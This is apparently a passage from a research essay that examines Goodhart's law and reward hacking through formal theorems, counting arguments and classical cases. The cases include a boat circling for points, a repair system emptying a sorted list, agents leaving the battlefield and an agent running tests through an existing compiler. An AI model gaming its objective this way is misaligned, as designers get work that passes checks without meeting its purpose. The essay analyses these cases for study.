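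Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. As the threshold $t$ rises,

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid U + X \ge t] \to \mathbb{E}[U],$$

so the candidates that pass are worth no more than the average candidate. The theorem requires the error to be independent of the true value and to have a much heavier tail. It also requires that when the sum of two errors is huge, the cause is nearly always one huge error and not two fairly large ones. The name "catastrophic Goodhart" is a little misleading here, since the result is as bad as choosing at random but no worse. Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring counterpart. If the error's tail is thin enough and the true value has no upper limit, selecting for ever higher scores raises the true value without limit.

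Some classical exploits seem to involve heavy-tailed errors. For example, the simulator's errors could probably add far more speed to Sims's twitching swimmers than any improvement in their strokes could.

Selecting hard on a proxy can be counterproductive even when the proxy correlates strongly with the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) derives a rule of thumb for errors that follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. If the correlation is 0.9, selecting more narrowly than about the top half can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, and few designers know their proxies well enough to confirm that.

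A thin-tailed error isn't a complete safeguard either. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2, for mediocre candidates (those with a true value between −1 and 1) and zero for all others. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre candidates with lucky errors. They say the true value approaches 0 as selection gets stronger. It should approach 1, because the best of the mediocre candidates need slightly less luck to reach a very high score. With either limit, further selection eventually stops helping.

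Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, neural networks that learn to predict which answers people will prefer, and found that their scores looked mostly thin-tailed. If the errors in those scores were also independent of true quality, heavily training a chatbot to score well on such a model should keep improving its answers. But earlier experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had found that the answers eventually got worse. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the errors depend on quality.

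### Strong, weak and benign forms

These results suggest that Goodhart's law is several laws. Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four outcomes by what happens to the true value as the score threshold rises.

| Form | What happens to the true value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Approaches its maximum, and the score stays informative | Heavy-tailed true value, thin-tailed error |
| Benign | Approaches its maximum, but the score says little about which top candidates are best | Normal true value and error |
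| Weak | Stays below its maximum | True value between 0 and 1, exponential error |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Larger errors for worse candidates |

The weak form can be mild. In an example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution. If the error averages 0.1, the true value of the selected candidates levels off at about 0.9. Beyond that point, more optimization wastes effort but does no damage.

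People who warn about loopholes usually have the strong form in mind. In the simplest version of Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, true values average 1, and a candidate with true value $U$ has an average error of $1 + 1/U$, so nearly worthless candidates tend to get enormous errors. The candidates that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.01. A strong search does far worse here than choosing at random, because the lower a candidate's true value, the less reliable its score.

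The terms "strong" and "weak" are not yet standard. El-Mhamdi and Hoang define the strong form as a negative correlation between score and true value among the top candidates. An independent power-law error can meet that definition, but Majka and El-Mhamdi would call the same case weak because the true value only returns to its average.

All these models treat optimization, whether by evolution, reinforcement learning or any other method, as choosing from randomly drawn candidates. But a real optimizer builds each candidate from earlier ones, so the order in which it finds them also matters.

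### What the objective leaves out

In the error models, the harm comes from chance. Russell describes a more systematic cause, which is that optimizers often push variables left out of the objective to extremes. This happens only if those variables are somehow linked to the ones in the objective, as when the robot has to divide limited effort between them.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) states the link as a theorem. The paper models a world with $L$ attributes and a person who always prefers more of each. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits which states $s$ are possible, and increasing any attribute raises $C(s)$. The person gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of the attributes, and the robot optimizes it as far as it can.

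If the robot settles in a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and get a higher score, so it would not have finished optimizing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends posts and videos. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the service starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and its objective includes only revenue and engagement. As it shifts resources towards these two, the total can rise to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. But the optimizer keeps going until revenue and engagement are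 at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero, for a total of about 14.

This is worse than the starting point but hardly a disaster, because in this version the neglected attributes can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers worse cases. Complete optimization ends with utility below any chosen level if at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough and if going too far in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state. Diminishing returns are one way to meet the second condition. Roughly, each further improvement in an attribute must bring less benefit for the resources it uses, with the benefit eventually shrinking to nothing.

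The argument from the classical cases lacks the premise that the flaw in an objective affects the *best* scores. Here shared resources supply it. The premise is reasonable for the boat race, where an agent can't use the time it spends circling in the lagoon to finish the course. It fits the empty list less well, because a correct sorting program would have passed the same tests, so throwing the numbers away didn't raise the best possible score. NeurIPS reviewers (2020) also questioned how far the theorem applies to real settings.

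Even in the model, the harm is avoidable. If the robot can keep the unmentioned attributes fixed, every gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. The person can also update the objective as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an objective covering the attributes that currently matter most, relative to the resources they require, makes the person better off for a while, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources. The harm in their main theorem comes from optimizing one fixed, incomplete objective to the end.

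A newer theorem reaches a similarly sweeping conclusion without assuming that any attribute is missing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about a designer's preferences an objective must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. In their simplest case, each outcome is safe with probability $p$ and attainable with probability $q$, and the agent picks the attainable outcome that its objective ranks highest. For the result to be safe with probability $v$, the objective must carry at least

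$$\frac{1}{q}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{p} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-p}\right]$$

bits of information. Suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the designer wants a safe result half the time. The bracket then comes to about 4 bits. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, though, and so has to supply enough information for many contingencies. If each outcome is attainable with a probability of one in a million, the objective needs about 4 million bits. For a realistic agent that manages software, Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be prohibitive.

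The most questionable assumption is that the outcomes' values are independent, so that learning one outcome is bad gives no information about any other. Ruling out a blackout in one city presumably also gives some information about how the designer values blackouts in other cities. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes come in groups of equal value, but the groups are still independent.

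They also prove a result in the other direction, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, even a tiny amount of information is enough for some proxy to beat the best policy chosen without information, if the agent optimizes that proxy gently enough. They also note that most past examples of reward hacking were benign and that designers could typically fix the objective.

### Hackable rewards

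Other researchers have asked which imperfect objectives are safe however an agent optimizes them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the rewards put in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are a policy's expected total rewards under each function. If one function is the proxy and the other is what the designer wants, this condition is nearly the same as the definition of an imperfect objective used so far.

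Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the rooms equally, but the proxy reward is 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. If the robot can't randomize its choice of rooms, this pair of rewards is unhackable. Because the proxy leaves out only one room, a higher proxy reward never comes with a lower true reward. A proxy that rewarded only the attic would be hackable, since cleaning only the attic would earn a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, but a lower true reward.

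The safe-looking proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. One policy always cleans only the attic, which earns 1 from the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, which earns only 0.5 from the proxy but is worth 1.5 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. In the finite decision problems they study, if an agent may use any stochastic policy (one that can choose actions at random), a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is trivial, meaning that it values all policies equally, or if both rank all policies identically. Restricting the agent to policies that score close to the maximum doesn't change this result. But if the agent has a finite list of policies with some real difference between them, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some nontrivial reward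 function that ranks the policies differently.

The theorem strongly supports the premise that real objectives are almost always imperfect, but it doesn't support the claim that optimizers exploit them. It guarantees only that the proxy and the true objective rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the cleaning example, a robot that maximises the proxy cleans both the attic and the bedroom, so the owner gets at least two clean rooms out of three and the reversed pair makes no difference. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". They point out that a reward for washing dishes also ranks solving climate change too low, but a robot is unlikely to come across a solution while learning to wash dishes.

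### Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning

Measuring how often a bad trade happens requires running the optimizer. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues did this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), using small simulated worlds that included grids, branching trees and environments with random rules. They generated pairs of random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two to make proxies of varying quality. For each proxy, they increased the optimization pressure in steps and checked whether the true reward fell from an earlier peak.

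The true reward fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. Karwowski and colleagues call the effect "common (albeit not universal)". Unlike the catalogues of exploits, this figure has a clear denominator, but random rewards are not a sample of the objectives that people write. The remaining 80.7 percent are not all successes, because a case in which the true reward rose a little and then levelled off at a poor value would not count as a fall.

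Their explanation is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function defines an uphill direction across it. An optimizer moves uphill on the proxy until it meets a face, then follows the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lead away from the true goal.

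A simple example with two quantities shows the effect. Suppose that $x$ is the amount of useful work a learner does and $y$ the amount of useless work. The true reward is $x$, but the proxy pays for both:

$$f = x + y.$$

Suppose useful work takes twice as much effort as useless work, so that $2x + y \le 3$. Starting from nothing, a learner that takes the steepest route increases both equally until it runs out of effort at $x = y = 1$. It can then raise the proxy only by replacing useful work with useless work, and it ends at $x = 0$ and $y = 3$. The proxy rises from 0 to 2 to 3, while the true reward rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0.

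If useless work takes twice as much effort as useful work, so that $x + 2y \le 3$, the learner again reaches $x = y = 1$, but this time it replaces useless work with useful work and finishes at $x = 3$, the best possible result. The two worlds differ only in how much effort each kind of work takes. The optimizer and the scoring rule are the same in both, and the rule is just as wrong about useless work. The outcome of the boat race similarly depended on how quickly the targets in the lagoon reappeared.

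Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping in time. It requires an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy's uphill direction and the true objective's. The learner stops once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below $\sin\theta$ times the steepness of the proxy. In the example, the angle is 45 degrees and the threshold is 1. The gain is about 1.41 per unit before the effort runs out and 0.45 afterwards, so the learner stops at the corner where $x = 1$.

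The rule makes the learner stop there in both worlds. This preserves all the useful work in the first, but gives up two-thirds of what was achievable in the second. In the experiments, early stopping also prevented every fall in true reward but gave up an average of between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment.

### Proxies that correlate with the goal

Many designers would defend a proxy by showing that it has correlated with success in the past. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on this idea. They start from a reference policy, such as existing human practice, and require the proxy and the true reward to correlate over the situations that policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward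 Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than the one used by Skalse and colleagues. It doesn't count harmless cases where the proxy and the true reward rank two policies in opposite orders but no optimizer would choose either policy.

However, the correlation does not limit how wrong the proxy can be in situations that the reference policy never visits. When people play CoastRunners to race, their points presumably correlate well with their progress, but their games contain little evidence about circling in a lagoon.

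Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate what a correlation does guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation, $g$ the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, and $\chi^2$ a measure of how far the new policy's behaviour differs from the reference. With both rewards in units of their standard deviation under the reference policy, the true reward improves by at least

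$$r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the guaranteed improvement is positive as long as $\chi^2$ is below about 2.8. At $\chi^2 = 5$, the formula gives −0.4, so the true reward might have fallen or risen. If the new policy enters situations that the reference policy never visits, the guarantee doesn't apply.

Liu and colleagues then train agents to do well under the worst true reward that the correlation allows. Across five environments, these agents did better in the worst case than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier method. This shows that a learner can use a flawed proxy without treating it as accurate everywhere. A defender of the general claim could fairly reply that the learner is now optimizing a different objective, but then the claim doesn't cover every learner that relies on a flawed proxy.

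None of these theorems shows that every strong optimizer exploits every imperfect objective. Those that come closest assume an extremely thorough optimizer and a world in which the highest-scoring outcomes are bad for the designer.

| Result | Main assumptions | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 | Independent normal true value and error | None of the four; stronger search improves the outcome |
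| Kwa and colleagues | Independent error with a much heavier tail than the true value | Gaming becomes more likely with strength, until selection is useless |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi, strong form | Worse candidates have larger errors | Gaming becomes more likely with strength, and does harm |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Shared resources, omitted attributes that can fall very far, a fixed objective and complete optimization | Every strong optimizer, within the model |
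| Marklund and colleagues | Independent values across outcomes, limited information and a highly capable agent | Every strong optimizer, within the model |
| Skalse and colleagues | Finite decision problem, all stochastic policies available | None of the four; almost every proxy is imperfect |
| Karwowski and colleagues | Small simulated worlds with random rewards | Some optimizers game some objectives, more often under greater pressure |
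| Liu and colleagues | Known correlation, behaviour confined to familiar situations | None of the four; limits the possible harm |

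## Do unintended solutions outnumber intended ones among high scorers?

The theorems about Goodhart's law reach different conclusions because they rest on different assumptions about which outcomes score highest. A simpler argument is meant to avoid such assumptions by counting behaviours. An objective measures only some of what the designer cares about, so most behaviours that satisfy it will fall short in some other way, and a search for one that satisfies it will probably find an exploit. Dharna and colleagues hint at this idea when they describe the rewards that agents hack as "underspecified".

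### Ten features, six checks

Suppose a designer wants a behaviour with ten features, each either present or absent. That makes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible behaviours. The objective checks six of the features and gives full marks to any behaviour that has all six. The other four features can occur in any combination, so

$$2^{10-6} = 16$$

behaviours get full marks. Only one of the 16 has all ten features, and the other 15 are exploits.

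The test that GenProg passed with an empty list works the same way. For the input 3, 1, 2, the test accepted any output in ascending order. Of the 1,111 possible lists of up to three single digits, 286 are in order, including the empty list, but only 1, 2, 3 is correct.

These counts leave out how likely a search is to produce each behaviour. Suppose that once a behaviour has the six checked features, each of the other four is present with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. The chance that a passing behaviour has all ten is then

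$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66.$$

The same objective and 16 behaviours now yield the intended solution about two times in three. The intended solution is more likely than not whenever the probability for each feature is above about 0.84.

Features often go together, which helps the designer. If the four unchecked features were always present or absent together, the chance would be 90 percent. But designers care about many features, and with 40 independent unchecked ones, the chance would drop to about 1.5 percent. It would also drop if effort spent on one feature left less for the others, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

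Most of the classical objectives were graded scores rather than pass/fail tests, so the share of exploits among high scorers can depend on the cutoff for "high". In CoastRunners, ordinary racing policies can earn a fair number of points, but every policy that scores above the best possible racing score is an exploit. An estimate of the share of exploits therefore means little unless the cutoff is stated.

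### The principle of indifference

The count also depends on how finely we describe behaviour. Suppose a cleaning robot can carry out the intended behaviour by 100 routes through the house, while each of the 15 exploits works in only one way. If we count routes separately, 115 behaviours pass and 87 percent of them are intended, even though the robot and the task have not changed.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and we draw a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we pick its two ends at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's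 midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method treats its own possibilities evenly, so the problem has no single answer until we specify how to draw the chord.

Belrose and Pope (2024) made a related objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They were responding to an argument that AI systems will probably learn to behave well in training while secretly pursuing other goals, because so many goals are compatible with good behaviour in training. Their objection applies to any inference from the number of high scorers, because such inferences rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability unless we have a reason to favour some. The principle works for the six faces of a die because people make dice to land on each equally often, but it fails for all the positions in which a die could come to rest, since dice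 almost never end up balanced on a corner.

Their main example is a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the training data contained 992 pairs. The number of functions that give the right answer for all 992 is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000 - 992},$$

and almost all of them are hopeless at the remaining pairs. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would practically never learn to add. In fact, networks do learn to answer problems that were not in the training data.

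Networks can also learn the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on everything else. These networks were almost perfect in training but scored less than 53 percent on a test where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training produced a network that scored perfectly in training and 98.5 percent on the test, even though there were bad networks nearby with almost the same training score.

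Several readers replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. A network is a long list of numerical settings, and many different lists can produce the same function. Simple functions tend to be produced by more lists, so counting lists rather than functions could favour networks that learn to add.

Suppose every program is 20 bits long. A behaviour that takes 5 bits to specify leaves 15 bits free, so $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ programs produce it. Only $2^8 = 256$ programs produce a behaviour that takes 12 bits. If the intended behaviour in the ten-feature example takes 5 bits and each exploit takes 12, about 90 percent of the passing programs are intended. But if one of the exploits takes only 3 bits, it accounts for 78 percent of the passing programs. Returning an empty list takes less code than sorting, so a count weighted by simplicity would have predicted GenProg's exploit.

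Belrose and Pope had already argued that "simple" is too ambiguous to settle the matter. If it means "having a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely things", it is only another word for "likely". One of their critics agreed that any count needs a measure, a rule for how much weight each possibility gets, but thought every reasonable measure would give most of the weight to unwanted outcomes. A commenter on the 2026 post argued along similar lines, and the post's author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments". The author replied that only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs without much difficulty. The author still agreed that counts provide some evidence.

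The objection succeeds against any argument that infers "more likely" from "more numerous" alone. But the addition example doesn't show that exploits are unlikely. Every answer in the training data was correct, and the new problems were of the same type as the old ones, so the objective rewarded only what the designers wanted. Belrose and Pope also say that deep learning must be strongly biased towards networks that generalize as people want, because otherwise it would not be economically useful. But companies keep the networks that work and retrain or abandon the others, so the networks in use are as selective a sample as the exploits in a catalogue.

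### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined whether models with equal scores also behave alike in new conditions. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data.

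Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D},$$

where $\beta$ measures how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious. Early data reveal only this difference. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. Yet in the first case about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 5 percent.

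Infinitely many pairs of values fit, so we can't count the good ones. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the fitting procedure's starting value of $D$. Drawing the starting values from a different distribution changed the distribution of forecasts. The objective did not distinguish good forecasts from bad ones among those that fit well, so the share of bad ones depended on the search.

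They found similar differences in much larger models. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on pixelated ones.

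They also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. All of them scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the task, but they relied on gender stereotypes to very different degrees. The correlation between a version's associations of occupations with women and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In a third experiment, 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure did about equally well on British test data, but their performance differed far more when they were tested on people from other backgrounds.

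High scorers can therefore differ in ways that the score doesn't capture. But these experiments don't show what share of high scorers are exploits, partly because D'Amour and colleagues sampled only models produced by small changes in training. They also didn't set a cutoff between good and bad models, and the share depends on that cutoff. If the accuracies on pixelated images followed a bell curve, about 97 percent of the classifiers would meet a minimum of 15 percent accuracy, but only about 1 percent would meet a minimum of 25 percent.

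D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the best possible score requires unwanted behaviour. In one such case, a skin cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious patches of skin. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have used information missing from the photograph, so a model that ignored the ink could not get the best score. When the best score requires unwanted behaviour, all the top scorers are unintended solutions, however we count them.

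### Eleven thousand trials of a walking robot

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, came closer to measuring a share. They used a four-legged robot whose gait depended on two numbers, $p_1$ and $p_2$, each between 0 and 1, and scored each gait by the distance the robot covered in ten seconds. They evolved gaits in a simulator, and the best gait from each of ten runs covered 1,294 mm on average in simulation but only 411 mm on the real robot. The real distances had a standard deviation of 425 mm, so some gaits must have transferred much better than others.

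The researchers could map the whole range of gaits because only two numbers varied. They ran 5,500 trials in the simulator and 5,500 on the real robot, and filled the gaps by interpolation. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one. Gaits scored high in both simulation and reality in only one small zone.

Roughly one in four peaks, then, was genuine. The share by area would be different, and Mouret and colleagues don't report it. It would also depend on the choice of $p_1$ and $p_2$, since describing the same gaits by two other numbers would stretch some parts of the map and shrink others. A gait that covered 1,300 mm in simulation and 800 mm on the floor would also be hard to classify as genuine or not.

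However, Mouret and colleagues report many good gaits that covered over 900 mm both in simulation and in reality, performing about as well as hand-tuned ones. The ordinary search missed them because the best simulated scores often relied on unrealistic effects, such as inaccurate slipping. So Mouret and colleagues added a second objective, a prediction of how closely the simulator would match reality for each gait. They needed only about ten trials on the real robot to learn the prediction. The resulting gaits covered similar distances in simulation and reality, and on the real robot they beat those from every other method in the comparison.

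*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) combines this approach with a search for many different high-performing gaits in a single run. Because the search is designed to produce variety, the share of exploits in the resulting collection depends on how the designer divides up behaviour. The humanoid that travelled without using its feet is an example. If the designer divides each of its two foot-contact measures into five intervals, there are 25 cells, and the no-contact cell makes up 4 percent of them. With ten intervals, there are 100 cells, and the no-contact cell makes up 1 percent.

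### Counting wrong patches

Software repair allows a more direct count, because a patch is a specific change to a program and a person can usually tell whether it is correct. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Long and Rinard (2016) studied SPR and Prophet, two repair systems that try small changes one at a time and look for patches that pass all the tests. The benchmark, which GenProg's developers had compiled, contained 69 real faults in eight large programs.

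Long and Rinard let each system search for up to 12 hours per fault and recorded every passing patch. They focused on the 24 faults for which some version of the search space contained a correct patch. The table gives Prophet's results for two of those versions. In the standard version, a new condition could only test whether a value equaled or did not equal a constant. The extended version also allowed "less than", "greater than" and comparisons between two variables. The last column covers only faults with a correct patch somewhere in the search space.

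| Programs | Conditions | Passing patches | Correct patches | Share correct | First passing patch was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | Standard | 285 | 18 | 1 in 16 | 10 of 13 faults |
| PHP | Extended | 447 | 13 | 1 in 34 | 7 of 13 faults |
| All others | Standard | 2,564 | 7 | 1 in 366 | 5 of 6 faults |
| All others | Extended | 10,968 | 6 | 1 in 1,828 | 4 of 6 faults |

Wrong patches that pass the tests are exploits by the definition used here, and they far outnumber the correct ones. Long and Rinard attribute the better ratio for PHP to its 8,471 tests, while the other programs have between 12 and 773. For three of the PHP faults, every passing patch was correct. The true shares of correct patches may be even lower than the table suggests, because Prophet tries the patches most likely to be correct first and often doesn't finish the list.

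The extended conditions quadrupled the number of passing patches outside PHP but added no correct ones. Many of the extra patches were presumably the same wrong fix written differently, since "x is not 0" and "x is greater than 0" often have the same effect. So even a count of actual patches depends on which conditions the system can write.

Prophet's first passing patch was correct for five of the six faults, despite odds of 1 in 366. Prophet had learned from earlier human repairs which kinds of change tend to be right, and it tried those first. GenProg and two similar systems, whose searches Long and Rinard describe as no better than random, each produced correct patches for only one or two of the 69 faults. Those systems could also reach fewer correct patches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search order. For 45 of the 69 faults, none of the search spaces contained a correct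 patch, so any passing patch, including Prophet's, had to be wrong.

Prophet's success seems to count against the general claim, even though its ranking adds information about what programmers want. One could say this information makes Prophet's real objective better than the tests alone, and Long and Rinard conclude that repair systems need information beyond the tests. But the ranking affected only the order of the search and left the pass mark unchanged. Every search has some order, so an imperfect objective alone doesn't determine whether the result is an exploit.

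A larger search space made Prophet's results worse. The largest space contained correct patches for all 24 faults, compared with 19 in the standard one, but the first patch to pass was correct for only 6 faults, down from 15. It was wrong for 11, and no patch passed within 12 hours for the other 7.

### When a count is informative

The counting claim holds when the candidates form a definite list, most of those that pass are wrong, and the search picks among them roughly at random. Random search over patches comes close to meeting these conditions. The claim also holds for any search method when no intended solution reaches the top score, as with the ink marks. For gaits, network settings and other continuous ranges, the share of exploits is undefined until someone specifies how the search draws its candidates. A rough answer may be possible if every plausible way of drawing them gives a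 similar share, but nobody has shown this for the classical cases.

Even a large majority of exploits among high scorers doesn't by itself make gaming more likely as optimization gets stronger. In the ten-feature example, all 16 passing behaviours get the same score. A stronger search might find all 16 where a weaker one finds two or three, but it can't use the score to choose among them. If the search stops at the first behaviour that passes, the result depends on which one is easiest to reach.

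## Why are exploits often easier to reach than intended solutions?

Lehman and colleagues say that it is "often functionally simpler" for evolution to exploit a loophole than to achieve what the researcher wanted. They give no measure of simplicity, but they apply the idea to several cases. Falling over was simpler for Sims's creatures than walking, and returning an empty list was easier for GenProg than repairing a sorting program. Their remark is about how soon a search reaches an exploit, which can be quite different from how many exploits exist.

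Imagine a learner that has four possible actions at each step and picks among them at random. One sequence of three actions produces an exploit, and one sequence of eight produces the intended solution. The chances of hitting each in a single try are

$$\frac{1}{4^3} = \frac{1}{64} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{4^8} = \frac{1}{65{,}536}.$$

If one exploit takes three steps and the one intended solution takes eight, the learner finds the exploit first about 99.9 percent of the time. If the solution takes three steps and the exploits take eight each, the learner finds the solution first about 99 percent of the time, even when there are 15 different exploits.

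Real learners soon stop acting at random. They do more of whatever earns a reward, so the first rewarded behavior they find can shape everything they try afterwards.

### Flipping a brick

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes the robot arm that flipped a toy block. The researchers wanted a simulated arm with six joints and three fingers to stack one Lego brick on another. The arm had to reach the first brick, grip it, lift it and line it up accurately with the second, all within 150 steps, or 7.5 simulated seconds. When the researchers rewarded only a finished stack, no agent learned the task, because random movements almost never stack the bricks.

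The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for the earlier stages. In the published version, the arm earns 0.125 per step when its fingers are around the brick, 0.25 when it has lifted the brick and 1 when the bricks are stacked. The arm flipped the brick while the researchers were still working out these rewards. Flipping doesn't require a firm grip or alignment with the other brick, so an arm moving at random is much more likely to flip a brick than to stack it.

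The flip may not have been the highest-scoring strategy, though. If the rewards already had their published sizes, an agent that earned the lifting reward at every step would have collected at most 37.5 per attempt, while agents that stacked reliably collected more than 100. In that case, unlike the boat's circling, this famous example of specification gaming was a poor solution that a better search would have replaced.

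The same doubt applies to the agent that held on to the brick and never stacked it. Stacking the brick would have meant a brief loss of reward before a larger gain, and the agent had never experienced that gain.

### Rewards that arrive early

Shaping rewards exist to make hard tasks reachable, and the arithmetic shows how well they can work. If the eight-step solution also earns a reward at its halfway point, and the learner can repeat the first half once it has found it, the learner needs about

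$$4^4 + 4^4 = 512$$

tries on average instead of 65,536. With a reward after every correct step, it needs only about 32 tries, fewer than the 64 it needs to find the three-step exploit. But each added reward is also a place where the learner can stop.

This happened to the StarCraft II agents that kept damaging the same shields. In the battles from *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), a separate agent controls each unit in one army and sees only what is near that unit, while the game's own scripted program controls the enemy. The researchers wanted the agents to win battles, but by default the agents also got reward for damaging and killing enemies. Some enemy units have shields, which the agents must destroy before they can damage the unit's health. In an early version, as Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues, the agents passed up chances to kill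 these units and waited for the shields to recover.

Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and a regenerating shield worth 50. Killing it earns 150 points for damage plus a bonus, while destroying its shield four times earns 200 points and leaves it alive. An agent gets its first reward for damage as soon as it lands a shot, but the whole team has to destroy every enemy before time runs out to win. The agents could therefore learn that hitting shields earns reward before they had ever won a battle.

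Early reward is only part of the explanation, since dealing damage endlessly might also have scored higher than winning quickly. The highest score would probably have come from draining the shields for most of the battle and then winning just before the time limit, in which case the agents had not found the best exploit either.

### Leaving the work to another program

The same project produced the agents that wandered out of bounds, where the game's built-in program took over their units. This exploit did not depend on shaping rewards. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that the rewards were rising and his team thought the agents were learning to fight, until it looked at what the agents were doing.

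Fighting well is difficult for these agents. They have to attack the same enemy together without wasting shots on one that is about to die, and in some battles they have to keep retreating so that a stronger enemy can't catch them. Five units with ten actions each have 100,000 possible combinations of actions at every step. Running away requires no teamwork, because each unit only has to keep moving in much the same direction. The exploit was also easy because Blizzard, the game's maker, had already written a program that could fight. The coding agent that ran its test programs through an existing C compiler, instead of writing one, similarly took advantage of other people's work.

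Samvelyan's team repaired the boundary and also turned off a feature that makes idle units return fire automatically. In the published results, a learning method called QMIX won more than 95 percent of its test battles in each of the five easiest scenarios. The two armies are identical in at least one of these, so the built-in program would presumably win about half the time against itself. Leaving the field was therefore probably a worse way to win than learning to fight, but it was much easier to find.

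### Simple patterns in the data

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune ran the experiment with alternating food and poison to study why neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn something new. They evolved networks that could also change their own connections during their lifetimes. Each network encountered objects such as apples and mushrooms several times, with a reward or punishment for eating them. The researchers randomly changed which objects were poisonous in each generation, so that each network had to learn this rather than inherit the answers.

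According to Lehman and colleagues, the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they could sense. Reversing the last response requires remembering only one event, while the intended solution requires remembering every object. The simple rule may also have scored higher, since a network that learned about each poison by eating it would make at least one mistake per poison. The researchers solved the problem by presenting the objects in random order.

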